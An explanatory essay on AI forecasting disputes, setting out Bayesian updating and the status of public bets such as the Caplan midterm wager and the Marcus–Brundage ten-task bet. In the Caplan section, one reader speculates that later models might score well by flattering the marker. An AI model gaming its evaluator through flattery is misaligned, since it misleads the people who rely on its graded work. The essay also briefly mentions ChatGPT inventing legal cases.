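# When AI's effects become undeniable to sceptics, and what evidence would count

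## What sceptics deny and what it would take to settle it

Forecasters have disagreed for decades about how much artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world, and the disagreement sharpened after chatbots became widely used in late 2022. Some now expect drastic change within a few years, with AI systems doing most office work and much of science. Sceptics expect slow change, or very little. People on both sides have used wagers, dated scenarios and joint statements to record what would prove them wrong. Readers can use these commitments to work out what a sceptic would have to concede, and when.

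These commitments rely on four terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work, but definitions vary. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, require only that AI match or surpass humans across a range of tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus requires it to match the best human experts, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. A system could meet the looser definition years before the stricter one. A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster gives a 50% chance that something has happened. It can differ from the most likely year. For example, someone who thinks 2030 is the most likely year but allows for long delays may have a median of 2040. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use, which can lag its invention by decades. Resolution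 criteria are the written rules for deciding who has won a bet or whether a forecast came true.

### Five denials

A sceptic may deny that AI can do the tasks, that it is useful at work, that it will affect economic statistics, that change will be fast, or that AI is dangerous. Few people deny all five.

On ability, the neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that AI is very good at coding and mathematical proofs but still weak at commonsense reasoning and at doing things in the real world. On speed, Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told the same outlet that AI which improves AI is "slowly arriving" and that AGI remains a long way off for technical reasons. (The essay *AI as Normal Technology* makes a fuller case for slow diffusion.)

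Sceptics are more guarded in denying that AI is useful. In a reply to Schubert (2026), *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Yarrow Bouchard accepted that narrow products can earn a lot of money, but argued that the soaring revenue of AI companies fits an investment bubble as well as it fits a technology on its way to AGI. Some sceptics say more bluntly that employers are buying systems that can't do the jobs of the people they replace.

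The economist Daron Acemoglu is the best-known doubter of large economic effects. In 2024 he limited his estimate of AI's impact to ten years and warned against believing the hype. Many economists still agree with him. Schubert describes a recent survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which polls experts about the future. It asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI outperforms top humans in research, coding and leadership and handles nearly all physical tasks. Even then, they projected annual growth of just 3.5% by 2050. Someone could therefore accept every claim about AI's abilities and still doubt that it will have large economic effects. Schubert suspects that the economists hadn't fully taken in the scenario before answering, which may well be right, but it means that another record on a coding test won't change their minds.

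The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, a prominent sceptic about AI danger, accepts that some of the dangers are real but thinks people exaggerate the risk of extinction. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he calls the dangers real and says that talk of doom may be counterproductive, and he kept to that distinction in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, lists the dangers he has in mind as bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that run without enough constraint.

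Pinker used to doubt AI's abilities as well. Scott Alexander, the blogger to whom Pinker addressed the letter, lists his doubts from 2019, 2022 and 2023 in a reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. In 2022, language models failed at problems such as counting the trophies on a table after someone puts down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that larger models would get past such failures and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 did. Pinker now admits, IT之家 reports, that he underestimated how capable language models would become. He can still deny the extinction risk without contradiction, because he thinks doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, and solving arithmetic problems has no bearing on that. But he also disputes that intelligence is a quantity that can simply keep rising past the human level, and a run of models each better than the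 last counts against that argument.

Evidence that AI is dangerous would also not settle disputes about its economic effects or its abilities. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid, for example, would not change the productivity figures or show that AI can do an accountant's job.

### Undeniable to whom?

"Undeniable" can mean that a sceptic loses on terms they accepted beforehand, that experts come to agree, or that the general public notices. Any of these can happen without the others.

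Losing on accepted terms is the strictest and narrowest sense, since it binds one person on one claim. Concessions made without agreed terms tend to be vaguer. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote an article complaining about how much attention a conference of effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers) paid to AI risk. In *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* he says that he was wrong. He takes back his dismissal of a group of people who turned out to forecast AI progress unusually well, but he doesn't adopt any of their particular forecasts, so his concession is honourable but hard to score.

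Expert agreement depends on which experts one asks. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. These researchers broadly agree that the risk deserves attention, but they are far from agreeing that catastrophe is likely. The economists in the other survey expected an economy much like today's. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the linguist Emily Bender complains about how journalists shape who counts as an expert. She says they treat people inside the industry with awe and ignore its critics or label them "sceptics".

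Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, thinks it will take a disaster to convince the public. According to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, he told The Guardian that he expects an event on the scale of Chernobyl late in 2026 or in 2027. His examples were an AI-driven attack that causes a massive blackout and an incident that paralyses the financial system for a week. There are already milder signs of public concern. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports a tally of American ballot measures on data centres in which 37 restrictions won, against a single measure in favour of expansion. But voters can object to a data centre's noise or electricity use without having any opinion on AGI, so the tally is better evidence that people have noticed data centres than of what they believe about AI.

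People also disagree about whether anyone can recognise a great change while it is happening. Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, thinks some changes are obvious at the time. He argues that once the first factories stood in the north of England, anyone who treated them as one development among many was missing their importance, and that AI is, at a conservative estimate, comparable. Seth told Live Science that we would know only in hindsight. From any point on an exponential curve, the curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind, so feeling that we are at a turning point is poor evidence that we are.

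### Why one event moves one person and not another

Take two people, Ana and Tom, who see the same striking thing happen. Ana had given a 50% chance to rapid change and Tom 5%. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if change is rapid ÷ chance of it if change is slow)

Suppose the observation is five times as likely under rapid change as under slow change. Ana's odds on rapid change go from 1:1 to 5:1, a probability of 83%. Tom's go from 1:19 to 5:19, or 21%. Both have multiplied their odds by five, but Tom still thinks slow change is much more likely.

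Suppose Tom thinks the observation is only 1.5 times as likely under rapid change as under slow change, perhaps because he would expect impressive demonstrations even if change were slow. His odds of rapid change then rise to 1.5:19, a probability of about 7%.

The distinction matters because more evidence closes the two gaps at very different rates. If Tom accepts the factor of five, a second independent observation of the same strength raises his probability to 57%. If he thinks the factor is 1.5, he needs eight independent observations to pass 50%. Ten high scores from one model would not count as ten observations, because they are not independent.

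OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a real example of this. The model set records on standard tests, but many users felt it was a step backward in daily use. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, declared the doomers' narratives wrong. The people he was referring to saw little reason to change their minds. If someone expects catastrophe within the next twenty years, one disappointing launch is about equally likely whether they are right or wrong, so the factor is close to one. The launch would have counted heavily against a prediction that depended entirely on that year's model.

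### Where the starting points come from

Fisher and Severini argue that people's estimates, whether 5% or 50%, come mostly from beliefs about history and much less from knowledge of the systems. They call the two camps "transformationalists" and "skeptics" and divide each by how certain its members claim to be. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a strong transformationalist, thinks a radical transformation is inevitable, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a weak transformationalist, thinks it is likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but fit different curves to the past. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think such forecasts have no real meaning or deserve less attention than nearer-term ones.

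They say the camps disagree on three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and whether we could recognise it, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovation will outrun the bottlenecks that slow it down. They think none of the camps' answers can be proven scientifically.

Their best example is the long quarrel between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil grants that each technology follows an S-curve, rising fast and then levelling off, but he thinks each successor climbs more steeply, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. Modis thinks the whole is itself an S-curve and that we are near its middle. Early data can't show which of them is right, because the two curves are almost the same well before the midpoint. An S-curve with ceiling *L*, growth rate *k* and midpoint *m* has the formula *L*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t*−*m*))), and the matching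 exponential is *L*e^(*k*(*t*−*m*)). When the S-curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential is only about 11% higher. An S-curve forecast is more cautious, but it can be too low. Modis fitted one to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected it to settle at around 72%; use in the United States is now about 92%.

Fisher and Severini conclude that the transformationalists carry the heavier burden of argument, because they need a favourable answer to all three questions. This seems right for Kurzweil, who traces his law back to the Big Bang, but it has much less force against someone who predicts that AI will do most programming by 2028. That forecast doesn't depend on a law of history, and a machine that does the work will affect the labour market whether or not philosophers call it intelligent.

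In his 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tries to quantify the burden of proof. He considers AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, and gives it more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. Many people find this too wild to believe. Karnofsky proposes turning that reaction into a starting probability, then working out how much evidence it would take to overcome it.

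One such starting point comes from a report by Karnofsky's own organisation, which uses only how long people have tried to build AGI, how much they have invested and the fact that they haven't yet succeeded. It gives a probability of 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Moving from 13% to Karnofsky's 50% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 7, and moving from 20% to his two in three takes a factor of 8. The comparison is rough, because the report is about AGI and Karnofsky is forecasting something slightly easier. Two observations as strong as Ana's would be more than enough for either change.

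Other starting points are much lower. If this is one century among a thousand or a hundred thousand, the chance that it is the most important one is tiny. Karnofsky answers that we live very near the beginning of computing, and perhaps of civilisation, but he admits that this still leaves a hundredfold gap, roughly, for further evidence to make up. Readers disagree about which starting point to use even for the near future. *the basic argument for ai safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and a critic replies that the figure for any given decade should be far less than 1%. A critic who starts at 0.5% and sees Ana's evidence gets to about 2.5%.

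Karnofsky also concedes that he is especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier, because the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries. Most of the forecasts now in dispute are for that period.

Schubert thinks the burden of proof has since shifted to those who expect very long timelines. Cautious people used to favour long timelines, he says, because the forecasts of early arrival rested on theory. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Bio Anchors* compared the computing power available for training AI with estimates of what the human brain uses. It gave a median of around 2052, but the result varied by decades depending on the comparison chosen. Forecasters can now use trends in what AI does. The research group METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take humans, and in May 2026 Schubert put the doubling time at three months. He gives the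 most weight to revenue growth, since people who use AI every day and pay for it are probably not wrong about its value. Very long timelines would require that growth to slow dramatically, and he wants those who expect a slowdown to argue for it.

Bouchard replies that a trend with no causal explanation is not evidence that it will continue. Nobody can pick shares by extending last year's price chart, and professional investors have seen the same revenue figures without concluding that AGI is near. A commenter, JoshYou, answered that the AI company Anthropic had tripled its revenue in a single quarter. He thought it would be stupid to project that rate over the whole year but expected growth to stay enormous even after it slowed.

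Bouchard seems right that revenue alone doesn't establish AGI. But Schubert has shown that a sceptic about economic effects is now predicting a break in a trend, so we can ask them when they expect it to happen.

### What makes a test fair

A fair test has fixed terms, a date, a judge whom both sides accept, and an outcome to which they give different probabilities.

The terms need to be fixed because people interpret ordinary words differently. The economists in the survey expected labour force participation to fall from 61% to 55% by 2050, which Schubert called a slight drop. Jacob Peacock, who broadly agrees with Schubert about AI, disputed this, pointing out that the rate has stayed between 58% and 67% since measurement began in the 1940s and that the pandemic moved it by only about three points. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in typed conversation, shows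 that people can also dispute the judge's reliability. Researchers have claimed for years that AI passes it, but Seth answers that it tests human gullibility. A fixed date is needed so that nobody can keep saying "not yet" indefinitely.

People forget the condition about probabilities. Suppose Ana and Tom agree that some event has a 75% chance of happening by the end of 2028 if change is rapid and a 15% chance if it is slow. Because Ana thinks rapid change is more likely than Tom does, she also gives the event a higher chance. If it happens, her probability of rapid change rises to 83% and his to 21%, as before. If the date passes without it, hers drops to 23% and his to 1.5%. Had they thought the event 90% likely whether change was rapid or slow, money might still change hands, but neither would have any reason to change their view afterwards.

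Vasco Grilo, another commenter under Schubert's essay, offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines "or what they supposedly imply". Bettors usually need to bet on the implications, because there is no agreed judge of whether AGI has arrived, whereas a statistics office publishes the unemployment rate every month.

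## Early bets against rapid AI progress and how they ended

In April 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who study trends in AI, offered to bet up to $1,000 against a claim made on the forum LessWrong. Someone had written there that AI had a better than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and had urged the leaders of effective altruism to raise the alarm. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu called the claim strongly overstated and looked for its implications that they could bet on.

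### Seven events by January 2026

They bet at even odds that no more than one of these things would happen by 1 January 2026:

- An AI scores above 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.
- A lab trains a single model with more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent.
- An AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
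- An AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, with one answer per problem.
- An AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot washes dishes, unloads the dishwasher and stacks the dishes in a cabinet at close to human speed, without breaking any.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

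The bet's terms required the robot's error rate to be below 1%, and in a dispute the pair would ask the paper's first author by email. They also excluded any benchmark result where test questions had been in the training data.

Two people accepted the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 from Barnett's side on the 2026 date. Nathan Helm-Burger took a version that ran to 2030 and staked $1,500 against $500, which made sense only if he thought there was at least a 75% chance that two or more of the events would happen. Barnett said he would probably lose that bet, but he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

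Several readers objected that the offer didn't contradict the post it was answering, since someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance can consistently turn down an even bet on a related event. Barnett replied that his events fell well short of AGI, so a person who gave AGI 30% should give them a much higher probability. That's true, but it doesn't establish that the probability has to be over 50%. Others pointed out that money is worth little to people who expect a catastrophe, and that locking up $1,500 for eight years to gain $500 is worse than buying an index fund. The shortage of takers is therefore weak evidence of what people believed.

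Barnett began to doubt his side of the bet within months. After a Google model did unexpectedly well on MATH, he downloaded the problems and found that many were simple enough for an ordinary maths program to solve. The previous record of 6.9%, which had made the test look hard, came from a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. He lowered his estimated chance of winning the 2026 bet to 50%, but said he had learned much more about how easy MATH was than about how good language models were at maths.

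In March 2023 he reviewed the list again and found problems with nearly all of it. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and the trend suggested models would score above 90% within a few years. The computing used in training had been doubling every six months and would cross his threshold if that continued for another three and a half years. Programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct. Most people drive well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime, so the Tesla condition was easier to meet than he had intended. Only the dishwashing robot still looked like a sound bet. He was shocked at how poor his reasoning had been, and surprised that more people hadn't accepted the bet.

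Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and almost three years before the deadline. Besiroglu followed on 23 December. Both paid, so nobody had to rule on the seven events.

The pair would very probably have lost anyway, since two events were enough to decide the bet against them. OpenAI's o1 model scored about 95% on problems from MATH in September 2024, and in July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores at the Olympiad. The pair could have disputed the MATH result on the grounds that test questions had leaked into training data. It is unclear whether the MMLU condition was met. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% in 2023, but the terms required 80% in each of the 57 subjects, and Barnett doubted that it had managed this. The programming and computing conditions never got a formal ruling either. The robot and Tesla conditions were still unmet three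 years after the offer. In early 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a play-money prediction market, gave the pair an 8% chance of winning.

Barnett did change a broad belief before he conceded. In *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, he moved his median for transformative AI from around 2070 to 2047. He defined this as the first year in which world output grows by more than 30%, or something equally momentous. Playing with ChatGPT had persuaded him that long chains of reasoning were a weaker barrier than he'd thought. He had also built a forecasting model that gave a median of 2037, and he now expected regulation to cause a delay of three to ten years instead of twenty.

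He still thought there was a large gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy, which was why he had been sceptical about AI's economic effects. One commenter argued that this wasn't good enough, because he had bet against the claim that dangerous AI was three to seven years away and lost, so he should now accept the claim.

But this doesn't follow. Suppose two of the events were 90% likely by 2026 if dangerous AI was close, and 60% likely if it was decades off. Someone who began with a 30% chance that it was close would raise that only to 39% on seeing them. If the events hadn't happened, the same person would have dropped to about 10%, so a win for Barnett would have been much stronger evidence than his loss was.

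Besiroglu conceded in a single dated line at the top of the offer. The line settles the terms but contains nothing about the rest of his views.

### An A in economics

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University who bets publicly on many subjects, had a more general reason for doubt. Just after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, he estimated in *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023) that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise, and said that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria. One reader replied that this method will be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that matters until it is too obvious to ignore.

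Barnett took the other side. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choosing, which gets one attempt at each. Caplan will mark them on the same scale as his students' midterms. If the AI earns an A or A-minus on at least five of the six, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise, Barnett owes Caplan $500, which Barnett paid in advance. If Barnett thinks an exam or mark is unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok.

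About three months after ChatGPT got a D on Bryan Caplan's midterm, a reader gave the same exam to GPT-4. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan awarded it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. GPT-4 got ten out of ten on both questions about what a named author had argued. It got three out of ten on a question about licensing car mechanics, because it missed the elementary point that licensing raises their wages if it cuts supply and leaves demand unchanged. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett marked the exam himself and also gave it an A, but he wasn't sure the model was good enough to win the bet yet.

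Caplan suspected that the answers from his blog had ended up in the training data. Friends assured him that they hadn't, and he tested the suspicion by giving GPT-4 the midterm from a new course with no earlier exams. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the top mark, as he reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. He compared himself to doubting Thomas and called GPT-4 "the real deal". The second exam is better evidence than the first because it rules out the simplest form of memorisation. One reader complained that GPT-4 had lost marks for disagreeing with Caplan's politics, and another wondered whether later models would do well by flattering the marker.

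Caplan admitted that base rates had been a poor guide. He had expected the AI to get a C in 2023, a B in 2026 and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam is an independent coin toss between an A and a B, the chance of at least five As in six, which Barnett needed to win, is 7/64, or about 11%. Three months later, after the first retake, Caplan put his own chance of winning at 10–15%. That leaves Barnett with 85–90%, which corresponds to a chance of roughly 90% that the AI gets an A on any given exam.

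He still declined to concede, saying he might win by luck. The bet appears to be open. In early 2025, Manifold traders gave him a 7% chance of winning.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, reproduces a "bettor's oath" in which Caplan promises to admit defeat, pay promptly and never protest that he was really right. The oath covers only the exams, and he has mostly not changed his mind about anything else. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, about a later wager on the size of the world economy, he doubts that AI will do anything dramatic soon and expects it to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did.

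In April 2026 Caplan conceded on his blog, *Bet On It*, that AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but he scoffed at the idea that it could cause human extinction. He had just paid one believer, Greg Colburn, $250, and Colburn will return $500 plus inflation if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Bets like this usually pay the pessimist first because nobody could spend their winnings after the world ended. Caplan has changed his mind about what AI can do in exams, but he still has doubts about its speed, its economic effects and its danger.

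### $25,000 on a crash

The third bet is on whether the AI market will crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt and Marcus agreed to it in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, about a year and a half before the deadline. If the market crashes, Marcus pays Remmelt $25,000, and if it doesn't, Remmelt pays Marcus $5,000. Marcus, an experienced market trader and forecaster (not the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus), is betting that customers will keep paying for AI.

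The stakes imply a probability. If *p* is the chance of a crash, Remmelt breaks even when what he expects to win equals what he expects to lose:

25,000*p* = 5,000(1 − *p*), so *p* = 5,000 ÷ 30,000 = 16.67%

Remmelt thought the chance was about 25%, so the bet was worth an average of $2,500 to him. Marcus thought it was about 4%, mostly from accidents such as fraud or turmoil at one of the companies, so the bet was worth an average of $3,800 to him.

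A crash means that at least two of three figures fall below a threshold. The latest figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are unaudited run rates, which multiply one month's revenue by twelve. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) doesn't name its sources, and OpenAI didn't respond when Reuters asked about the report. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) relies on one unnamed source. The figure in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, 2026) is much more reliable because Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, publishes quarterly results.

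| | Counts towards a crash if below | Latest figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, revenue for 2025 or 2026 | $1.6 billion | about $70 billion (run rate, September 2026) | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic, revenue for 2025 or 2026 | $400 million | over $65 billion (run rate, end of July 2026) | One unnamed source |
| Nvidia, data-centre revenue in any quarter | $8.5 billion | $89 billion (quarter to 26 July 2026) | Company results |

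The weak sourcing hardly matters here. At $70 billion a year, OpenAI takes in about $5.8 billion a month, so even if Axios's figure were three times too high, one month's revenue would still exceed the threshold for the whole year. The figures for 2025 don't help Remmelt either. Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief put its run rate that year at over $20 billion, which is more than $1.6 billion a month. Remmelt could still meet only the Nvidia condition, which would require the company's data-centre revenue to fall by over 90%, and one condition out of three isn't enough. Barring a major accounting scandal, Marcus has won, although the bet formally runs until the end of December.

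### What the revenue shows

Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, argues that this revenue should be taken seriously. Anthropic's run rate had reached $47 billion in May, after growing for five and a half months at a pace that would multiply it 85 times in a year. Wiblin also doubts that the companies sell at a loss. He says Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running the models, rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May. People dispute which costs belong in that calculation, but he thinks Anthropic probably charges more than twice what it costs to answer a prompt.

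The rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, has risen by 50% since December 2025, even though better chips are available and old ones normally get cheaper. This suggests that customers want more AI than the industry can supply.

Like Schubert, Wiblin infers from the spending that customers find AI useful, and he calls the claim that they don't dead. Some buyers may be experimenting or spending their own investors' money, but those explanations get weaker as the sums grow and customers renew. Sceptics now have very little basis for denying that AI is useful at work.

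Revenue is much weaker evidence about whether AI is transforming the economy, because a firm can pay for a coding assistant without producing more. AI revenue is also still small relative to the economy. Wiblin expects OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined run rate of over $200 billion by the end of 2026, which is less than 0.2% of world output. If Anthropic's growth rate continued, its revenue would equal the world's current output in early 2028, so forecasters who use revenue in their estimates of when AGI will arrive have to guess when that growth will slow.

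A healthy gross margin doesn't mean that the industry makes money overall, because it leaves out research and training costs. Wiblin puts this year's investment in AI infrastructure at around $600 billion and estimates that the data centres will need to bring in about that much every year to give investors a good return. He thinks that could happen if current trends continue for another couple of years, and that it wouldn't require superintelligence or social upheaval.

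Remmelt expects a crash by 2029 because he thinks AI companies are spending too heavily on data centres to sell products that are becoming interchangeable. He thought it most likely that investment would collapse while subscription revenue mostly held up. In that case, the thresholds he agreed to might never be reached, so he could lose his $5,000 without having to change his mind. He has not announced any change of mind.

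Marcus may have more to reconsider. Both men expected AI to develop more gradually than people who predict AGI in 2027 do, and Marcus thought it would probably improve steadily and keep its paying customers. He was right that customers would keep paying, but Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast that it is hard to call the growth gradual.

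## The Marcus–Brundage bet: ten tasks by the end of 2027

Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and policy researcher Miles Brundage have a bet on what AI can do, regardless of what anyone pays for it. Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which he and Marcus published that December, lists ten tasks, from following the plot of a film to making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery. If AI systems can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If they can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

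Brundage needs to be very confident to accept those stakes. If *p* is his chance of winning, he breaks even when

2,000*p* = 20,000(1 − *p*), so *p* = 20,000 ÷ 22,000 = 90.9%

Brundage also has to be confident about nearly every task. If the ten were equally hard and independent, he would need about an 89% chance on each to have a 91% chance of getting at least eight. At 80% each, his chance of winning would be only 68%. The tasks aren't really independent, because a much better model would probably improve at most of them, but Marcus still wins if three fail.

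The pair later added a note saying that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and that readers shouldn't infer Marcus's beliefs from them. They are right, because the stakes favour Marcus whenever Brundage's chance of winning is below 91%, so accepting them shows only that Marcus thought the chance was lower than that. The odds are also a slightly weaker guide to Brundage's beliefs than they look. Both men have promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charities. Brundage still risks losing control of ten times as much money as he could gain control of, but that hurts less than losing $20,000 he would otherwise have kept.

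Forecasters thought Brundage was badly overconfident. In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. If that were right, he would lose over $16,000 on average. These forecasts predate every model released in 2026, so they are a poor guide to who is ahead now. Metaculus forecasters were much more optimistic about AI doing some of the individual tasks by 2030, giving it a 99% chance of being able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it.

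One rule helps Brundage by letting judges count a task that nobody has attempted, as long as it is technically feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A single system doesn't have to do all ten tasks, but using a completely separate system for each wouldn't count. Both men must agree on the judges, who can take months to decide and have broad discretion. The pair left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

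### Where the ten tasks stand

| Task | What a judge would need to see | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film | Without reviews, the AI explains the characters and the twist, knows when to laugh, and summarises the film without spoilers or inventions | Arguable |
| Follow a new novel | Reliable answers about plot and motives, including what the text only implies | Arguable |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | *New York Times* length and quality, with reliable sources for the facts | Arguable |
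| Learn almost any new video game | Mastery of the basics within minutes or hours, then solutions to original puzzles in the game's world | Arguable |
| Write legal briefs | Persuasive argument and no invented cases | Arguable |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Repeated success from a plain-language description or a conversation with a non-expert, without gluing existing libraries together | Not done |
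| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | Not done, according to Marcus |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The same independence, at the level of the best screenwriters | Not done, according to Marcus |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | A result that changes how a field thinks, with little or no human involvement | Arguable, probably not |
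| Formalise published proofs | Twenty papers out of twenty, turned into a form that a computer can check | Arguable |

No task is clearly done. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten. He has a stake in the answer, and the judges might be more generous because they can count whatever is feasible. But even if they gave Brundage every arguable task today, he would have seven of the ten.

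In 2025 Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, and said he wouldn't be shocked if AI did none of them reliably. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of dated forecasts on LessWrong, scores this as correct because AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task but not any four. That is one reviewer's brief judgement. The forecast was also fairly safe, since a single system doing five tasks two years before the bet's deadline would have put Brundage well ahead of schedule. Brundage made a bolder forecast, listed in the same review, that "very roughly" something clearly superhuman in most respects would exist by the end of 2027.

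### The tasks a judge can check

A judge can largely check the answers to seven of the tasks. Reading a novel is probably the closest to done. The main difficulty is making sure that the model isn't just relying on reviews and study guides, so the book has to be new. Films add pictures, sound and timing. In February 2024 Google showed Gemini 1.5 Pro answering questions about a 44-minute silent Buster Keaton film, so getting a film into a model is no longer the obstacle. But critics have been writing about Keaton for a century, so a judge would want a new release, as well as some sign that the model understands the jokes.

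Obituaries and legal briefs are short and models write fluently, so success at these tasks depends largely on avoiding false statements. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers for submitting a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up. Niko Grupen of Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, now says that Astra handles legal work like a discerning lawyer and points out assumptions that lack support. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* takes his remark from OpenAI's launch announcement, so it is a customer's endorsement and doesn't measure how often the model invents cases. A judge of the bet could measure that by having the model write fifty briefs and looking up every citation.

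The best evidence on video games is Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7% with neutral software around the model and 99.9% with specialised software. But these games are small, closed environments, and the bet covers almost any new video game.

The coding task is harder than it sounds. AI agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, work that would take people weeks or months, but the results were imperfect. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% chance of completing software jobs that would take a person years or decades, provided the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. For a 90% chance of success, the forecast covers only jobs that would take a person hours or days.

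Marcus and Brundage want the AI to write bug-free code reliably. If bugs occur at random, at an average of one per 10,000 lines, a 10,000-line program has only a 37% chance of containing none. A 90% chance would require a rate of about one bug per 95,000 lines. Few human programmers would pass this task if it were read literally, even though the pair intended it to test expert ability, so the judges may well relax it.

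AI companies can train directly on work that a computer can check. Wiblin explains that a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training reinforces whatever worked. He says METR and many others have observed that the amount of feedback available seems to be the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest. AI is therefore likely to succeed first at the tasks that are easiest to judge, but Brundage can't win the bet with those alone.

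### Pulitzers, Oscars and Nobels

The other three tasks refer to prizes, and Brundage needs AI to complete at least one of these tasks to reach eight. The work has to be of prize-winning calibre but doesn't have to win the award, so someone has to judge whether it is good enough. For a novel, the judges could ask experienced readers to compare the AI's book with that year's Pulitzer finalists without knowing which book the AI wrote. Two fair panels might still disagree, and the terms don't specify how many readers would have to judge the AI's book good enough.

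A little evidence suggests that long creative work remains difficult for AI. *hurtling through 2026*, a check on forecasts for the year, considers whether AI can turn a one-paragraph prompt into an original text adventure with ten hours of play that is as good as the well-regarded *Counterfeit Monkey*. Two AI models, Sol and Fable, agreed that this had clearly not happened yet, though AI models may not be good judges of a game's quality.

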